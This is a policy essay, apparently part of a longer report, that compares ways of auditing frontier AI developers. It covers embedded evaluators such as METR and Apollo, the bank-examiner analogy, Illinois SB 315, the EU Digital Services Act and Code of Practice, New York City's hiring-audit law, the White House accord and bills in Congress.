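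Disagreement within a team can also be informative. METR reported that most of the staff on the November assessment put the speed-up at about twofold, but anyone who estimated differently can't easily explain why publicly. Under the confidentiality rules METR (2026) describes, staff shouldn't comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and should leave sweeping judgments about the companies to official statements. Developers would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but the rules make it more important for the official report to record dissent.

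The most obvious weakness is the small number of evaluators. Gyges cites METR's figure of about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, against thousands at Anthropic. Even if Anthropic employed just 2,000 people, fifteen interviews would reach less than 1% of them. Six evaluators can't watch a company of that size, and the essay is right that they couldn't even keep a record of everything it does. They can answer a narrow question well, as METR did with the speed-up, provided they choose the question. At OpenAI, METR will set its own priorities within one training run and the agreed access, which is a realistic amount to cover. Its findings can't be assumed to apply to OpenAI's other runs.

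Anthropic let METR in and can ask it to leave, so METR still depends on the company for access, as described earlier. Working inside the company may even make that dependence stronger, because an organisation that has built its plans around one company's internal data has more to lose.

### Apollo's principles and the replies to these objections

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes organising the work around specific safety claims. The developer states, for example, that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers. The evaluator then tries to verify or falsify the claim and reports the result publicly. Apollo borrows much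 of this from auditing in other industries and regards it as a minimum.

Having evaluators check a list of specific claims helps with several of the problems above. A small team knows what it has to examine, and readers can see which claims it didn't get to. An evaluator that is friendly with the company also finds it harder to offer vague reassurance if it has to mark each claim "verified", "falsified" or "couldn't assess".

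Cotra doubts that the field is ready to verify companies' claims about losing control of AI. She thinks most of these claims are too imprecise to verify, no company has published a set that covers the important questions, and there are no settled methods for testing them. She would rather send evaluators in to investigate like scientists, with their own hypotheses. The Hugging Face breach gives her argument some support, because a team that spent the summer checking OpenAI's stated claims might never have looked at what the company's agents did during an internal security test.

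Each approach depends on the other more than its supporters tend to admit. Apollo wrote its four claims because developers hadn't, so someone first had to work out what was worth claiming. And when an open-ended investigation finds nothing, readers can't be sure where the evaluators looked. For now, it seems sensible for evaluators to spend most of their time on a short list of claims and be free to spend the rest on whatever looks wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

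Apollo and METR have negotiated mainly for the right to describe the limits of their evaluations. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and regards OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI approved and declined. This is an improvement over older contracts, which might not have let an evaluator say that it had seen anything at all, and a company will now have to explain each refusal. The right helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the company hand over missing records or act on the findings.

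### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei compared outside evaluators at AI companies to the teams of examiners that American regulators keep inside the largest banks. Their daily work may look alike, since both sit in the company's offices, read its internal reports and question its staff, but their legal positions are completely different.

| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
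|---|---|---|
| Employer | A public regulator | A nonprofit or a private firm |
| Right to enter | Set by law | Set by the company's agreement |
| Access to records | All the bank's affairs, with power to question officers under oath | What the agreement allows |
| After a bad finding | The regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | The evaluator can publish what the company doesn't redact |
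| Who can end it | The bank can't | The company can |

Gyges writes that bank regulators send people to prison. Imprisonment takes a prosecutor and a court, but the regulator's own powers are enough to make a bank listen. The main federal supervisor of national banks gets most of its budget from fees that the banks have to pay, so its examiners can be paid with the industry's money without depending on the goodwill of the banks they examine. A pooled fund would allow a similar arrangement in AI.

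These powers haven't made examiners reliable. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades by its London office, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners on site, a team about ten times the size of METR's at Anthropic. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of important reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up when the bank reported repeated breaches of its risk limits. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had 31 open findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough.

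Cultural capture was part of the problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study its supervision of banks. He reported in 2009 that its staff were too deferential to the banks and often afraid to speak up within the Fed. If public servants with legal powers and no need to be invited back could come to see things as the banks did, an AI evaluator who shares a research centre with the company's staff probably could too.

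The usual remedy is to rotate examiners. One of the more informative tests comes from small and medium-sized American banks, where federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. Because both examined the same banks in an order set by law, the difference came largely from who did the examining. The paper attributes it mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of getting a job there.

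AI evaluators should rotate between organisations, because replacing one METR employee with another may change little if the whole organisation shares the same friends and assumptions. Comparing different evaluators' findings would also help, since nobody could have known from the state supervisors' reports alone that they were lenient.

There should still be a rule about evaluators taking jobs at the companies they evaluate. American law bars senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they recently supervised for a year after they leave the regulator. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such periods are harder on a small nonprofit than on a regulator with thousands of staff, since a handful of developers employ most of the people who do this work. Even so, they seem worthwhile, if only because an evaluator negotiating a salary with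 a company shouldn't also be judging its risk report.

A developer could already copy the alternating examinations used in bank supervision. It could ask METR and Apollo to judge the same claim separately, six months apart, and let each publish before seeing the other's draft. It could also send both unredacted reports to a body that has authority over management, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Transluce's. But bank examiners have a statutory right to return even when the bank no longer wants them there, and an agreement with a developer cannot give evaluators that right.

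## Laws and public commitments that require audits

Few laws require AI developers to let an auditor in every year. Illinois is the first American state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The European Union's audit requirement for the largest online platforms and New York City's for hiring software both took effect in 2023, so there is already some evidence about what audit mandates achieve.

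### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's central section.

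That section requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on each new model and make no materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The auditor therefore checks whether the company kept its promises, most of which it wrote itself. An auditor can look for test records if the framework commits the company to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but has much less to check if the company commits only to test when appropriate. The chatbot that occasionally recommends a lethal dose would probably fall outside the audit, because Illinois, like California, counts only dangers that could cause mass harm in a single incident.

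The act lets a company choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a consulting contract might not, and the prospect of earning next year's audit fee almost certainly doesn't. The auditor in the earlier fee model could satisfy all these rules and still lose an expected $4 million by reporting honestly. The act also doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client.

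Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have such standards, but AI auditors have almost none, so at first the audit firm and its client will largely decide what the phrase means.

The access clause is broad but ambiguous. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports only because Anthropic agreed, whereas an auditor in Illinois could insist on seeing both versions. But "materials" suggests documents, and the clause doesn't mention interviews or tests of the models, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to allow them. The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. These restrictions answer the security objection, as long as the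 auditor can still record enough to support its conclusions.

The report must assess the company's internal controls, describe any material deviations and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow.

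The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can also request access to the report, but the act specifies "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to see one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit. But officials have no routine right to an unredacted report, so they would have to notice from the redacted version if a company had removed too much.

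The act doesn't stop a company from releasing a model after a bad audit or require it to follow the auditor's recommendations. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderate-assurance audit would cost $1 million or more. A company might therefore pay no more for skipping its first audit than for having it, and bad publicity will probably deter companies more than the penalty.

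Illinois will also charge large developers part of the cost of administering the act. Lawmakers could later use the same charge to pay auditors and have the state assign them, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### What California and New York left out

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois modelled its act largely on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires independent audits. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report, with each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. New York's amended act closely follows SB 53.

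Lawmakers in California and New York had considered requiring yearly audits. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the clause. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but its supporters gave up that requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

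*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies verify their claims. But without an audit duty, officials have to rely mainly on incident reports, company summaries and what whistleblowers tell them to verify those claims.

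California has since begun to regulate the auditors themselves. SB 813 was originally a liability shield. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, an account of new state laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, it now directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for private verifiers. A companion measure, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

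A workable system needs both a requirement to hire auditors and standards for who qualifies. California is thus setting only the standards, while Illinois will require companies to hire auditors but says little about their qualifications. California should also be careful about whom its ban covers. A university researcher who tests whether a chatbot meets a company's public promise is auditing it in the ordinary sense, and if the ban applied to her, companies could use it as another legal threat against her.

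### The European rules

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, but the independence rules are more precise than those in Illinois. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't take a fee that depends on the result, and it can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, though in that time it could still come to rely on the company's fees.

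The access clause is also stronger. The company must give auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their oral or written questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The European Commission and the national regulator get the complete report, and the public gets a redacted one within three months. A company that breaks the underlying rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

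Few of these audits cover frontier models, which come under the EU's AI Act. Developers can show compliance with the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. To count as independent, evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially, and the developer must not control their conclusions. Signatories also promise that once a model is released, they will give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought.

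Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is realistic because there are few evaluators, but a signatory could also qualify for it because it offered unattractive terms. Signatories send the outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office with their own report on the model, or explain why there are none. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

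Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the AI Act's duties bind all five, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table compares these mandates with New York City's hiring law and with the White House accord of September 2026.

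| | Illinois SB 315 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU code of practice | New York City Local Law 144 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The platform | The developer | The employer or software vendor | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer | The platform | Not specified | The employer or vendor | Not specified |
| Guaranteed access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Data, premises and answers to questions | Adequate access for the tests | None | None |
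| Meaning of independence | No financial interest either way; no fee tied to results | The same ban on fees tied to results; limits on other services; ten-year maximum | No dependence on the developer or control by it | No part in making or using the tool; no job or financial interest | Undefined |
| Who receives the report | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | The platform; regulators get the full report | The developer; the AI Office gets a copy | The employer or vendor | A committee of the developer's board |
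| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A redacted report | Sometimes a summary | A summary of the results | Nothing required |
| After a bad result | Possible fine; no duty to stop a release | A written response within a month; possible fine | Possible fine under the AI Act | No duty to repair or drop the tool | The committee is supposed to make sure of repairs; no penalty |

In every column, the company or its supplier chooses the auditor, whereas the Gujarat experiment's main change from the earlier system was to take that choice away from the companies being audited.

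### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for race and sex bias within the year before use. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

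For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at the score along with everything else can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to announce or defend this decision. A website with no audit could therefore belong to an employer that uses no such tool, has judged itself exempt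 or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance".

Employers' discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If those 30 then decide that they are exempt, as do half of the other 70, the public will see 35 audits, all with ratios of at least 0.8. Employers with low ratios have a clear motive to claim an exemption, because publishing the ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

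The city did little to find out who was exempt. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

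The few audits that took place also had problems. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the scheme for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors had great trouble getting data from employers and vendors. The law specified a calculation but gave nobody a right to the data needed for it. The researchers also found that people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

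Illinois avoids part of this problem because a company's revenue and computing use are much easier to check than the weight a recruiter gives to a score. The state will also publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, so anyone can see if a well-known developer is missing and ask why.

### The first platform audits

Platforms had less room to exempt themselves from the Digital Services Act because the European Commission named the companies it covered. These companies published their first audits in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI audited X. Several reports ended in a negative opinion, which the Commission's rules require if the auditor reaches a negative conclusion on even one duty. In those reports, auditors said that the companies paying them had broken the law, so a mandate can produce unwelcome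 findings even when the company picks the auditor.

The act uses vague terms, such as "diligent" for the way a platform must assess its risks, and there were no settled standards for applying them, so auditors often relied on definitions the company had supplied. In some reports they gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among those the public most wanted to know about. Daphne Keller (2024), a platform law scholar at Stanford, warned in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that this kind of regulation pushes companies towards whatever they can standardise and count. An auditor can easily check whether a platform answers complaints on time, but it is much harder to check whether its recommendations harm teenagers.

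An older American case shows that a mandated audit can miss a serious privacy failure. In 2011 Facebook agreed with the Federal Trade Commission to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that the controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica held data taken from its users without their consent. PwC may still have competently assessed the controls it was shown.

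### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks in the two-page text:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they follow their developers' intentions, both in training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
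2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles the three lines model that large companies already use, but adds an outside auditor. If the companies follow it, both internal and external findings will reach directors without passing through the managers who want to launch.

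The accord creates no legal duty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The companies set no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed the commitments below with the administration's AI task force. The new list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

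| Deadline | What each of the six companies has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is complying |

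Under these dates, the auditor would be in place up to a month before the company needs to have standards to audit against. Hiring early makes sense because good auditors are scarce, but an auditor hired before the standards exist may well help write them, and would then be judging its own work. Each company's standards are also internal, so the six could adopt quite different ones.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments don't require anyone to publish the results. The accord also doesn't guarantee access, and Desai points out that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. For example, both could announce on 31 December that they had hired an external auditor, even if one gave a team from METR several months inside the company and the other paid a consultancy to spend a fortnight reading policy documents.

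The deadlines still have some value because they let journalists ask six named companies on 1 January who their auditors are, what those auditors may see and whether they can publish. A company can refuse to answer without breaking any law, but the public will learn something from its refusal.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None had become law when Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reviewed them on 4 December. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, so Illinois's audit requirement would stay in force.

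Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the bill most closely tied to audits by private firms. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the bipartisan bill would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of this kind. Trahan has since revised it, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Auditors under such a law would have to measure companies mostly against the companies' own promises, as in Illinois.

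Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A bad evaluation would then have an immediate consequence, which it doesn't have under any audit law now in force for frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The companies couldn't ask them to leave, so they would resemble resident bank examiners much more than anyone from METR or Apollo does today. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

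The proposals thus differ over whether private firms or public officials should conduct audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that would rely on a new market of private assessors. It argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a high-assurance audit at several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, five audits would cost a modest $25 million a year.

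But government evaluators can run short of staff. Under the framework that the institute examined, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if the centre missed its deadline. Congress would therefore weaken the requirement if it gave the centre less money.

### Mandates now or later

*Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* (Berlinger and Correa, 2026), published before the governor signed the bill, reports that some industry groups opposed the audits. People who don't share the industry's interests may also doubt the timing. CDT, which studies how to make outside assessment work, writes that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Cotra, who has helped investigate a frontier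 developer from the inside, doubts that most safety claims are precise enough to verify.

If lawmakers require audits anyway, the sceptics expect auditors to check what is easy to check. An auditor can confirm that a risk policy exists, is signed and went to the right committee without learning whether the model is dangerous. Companies would then advertise the clean report. A weak standard may also be hard to replace once audit firms have built a business around it. Singer and colleagues accept part of this argument. They warn that premature rules can entrench ineffective policies, but also that delay can leave society exposed to serious risks.

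Supporters of early mandates can point to the history of financial auditing. After the crash of 1929, Congress required public companies to have independent accountants certify their accounts, although American accountants didn't formally adopt general auditing standards until 1948. In 1938, the drug company McKesson & Robbins was found to have invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, much of it inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. The profession soon told auditors to inspect inventory in person. The early audits were poor, as the sceptics would have predicted, but the profession developed better standards by doing audits and seeing where they failed.

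AI developers may not give auditors that long to learn. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of one major release every 110 days. At that rate, a company would release three or four more models between December 2026 and the start of the Illinois duty. Audits before then will depend on each company's consent, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to help auditors learn.

The two sides may be arguing about different parts of a mandate. Lawmakers don't need a mature science of AI testing to let auditors question staff, bar them from also selling the company consulting, or require that a regulator get the full report. The Digital Services Act settled all three before anyone had audited a platform under it. Specifying which test results should stop a release is much harder, and the sceptics are right that lawmakers could easily choose the wrong threshold. New York City did roughly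 the opposite of the Act, prescribing an exact ratio but leaving employers to decide whether the law covered them and auditors to plead for data. The law's poor results are therefore a better argument for strict rules on scope and access than for waiting.

Lawmakers can also plan to revise the law later, which is a sensible way to start before the standards are ready. From 2029, the Illinois agency must report every year on what it has learned and recommend any changes the act needs. It would learn more from the audits if it could read them without redactions.
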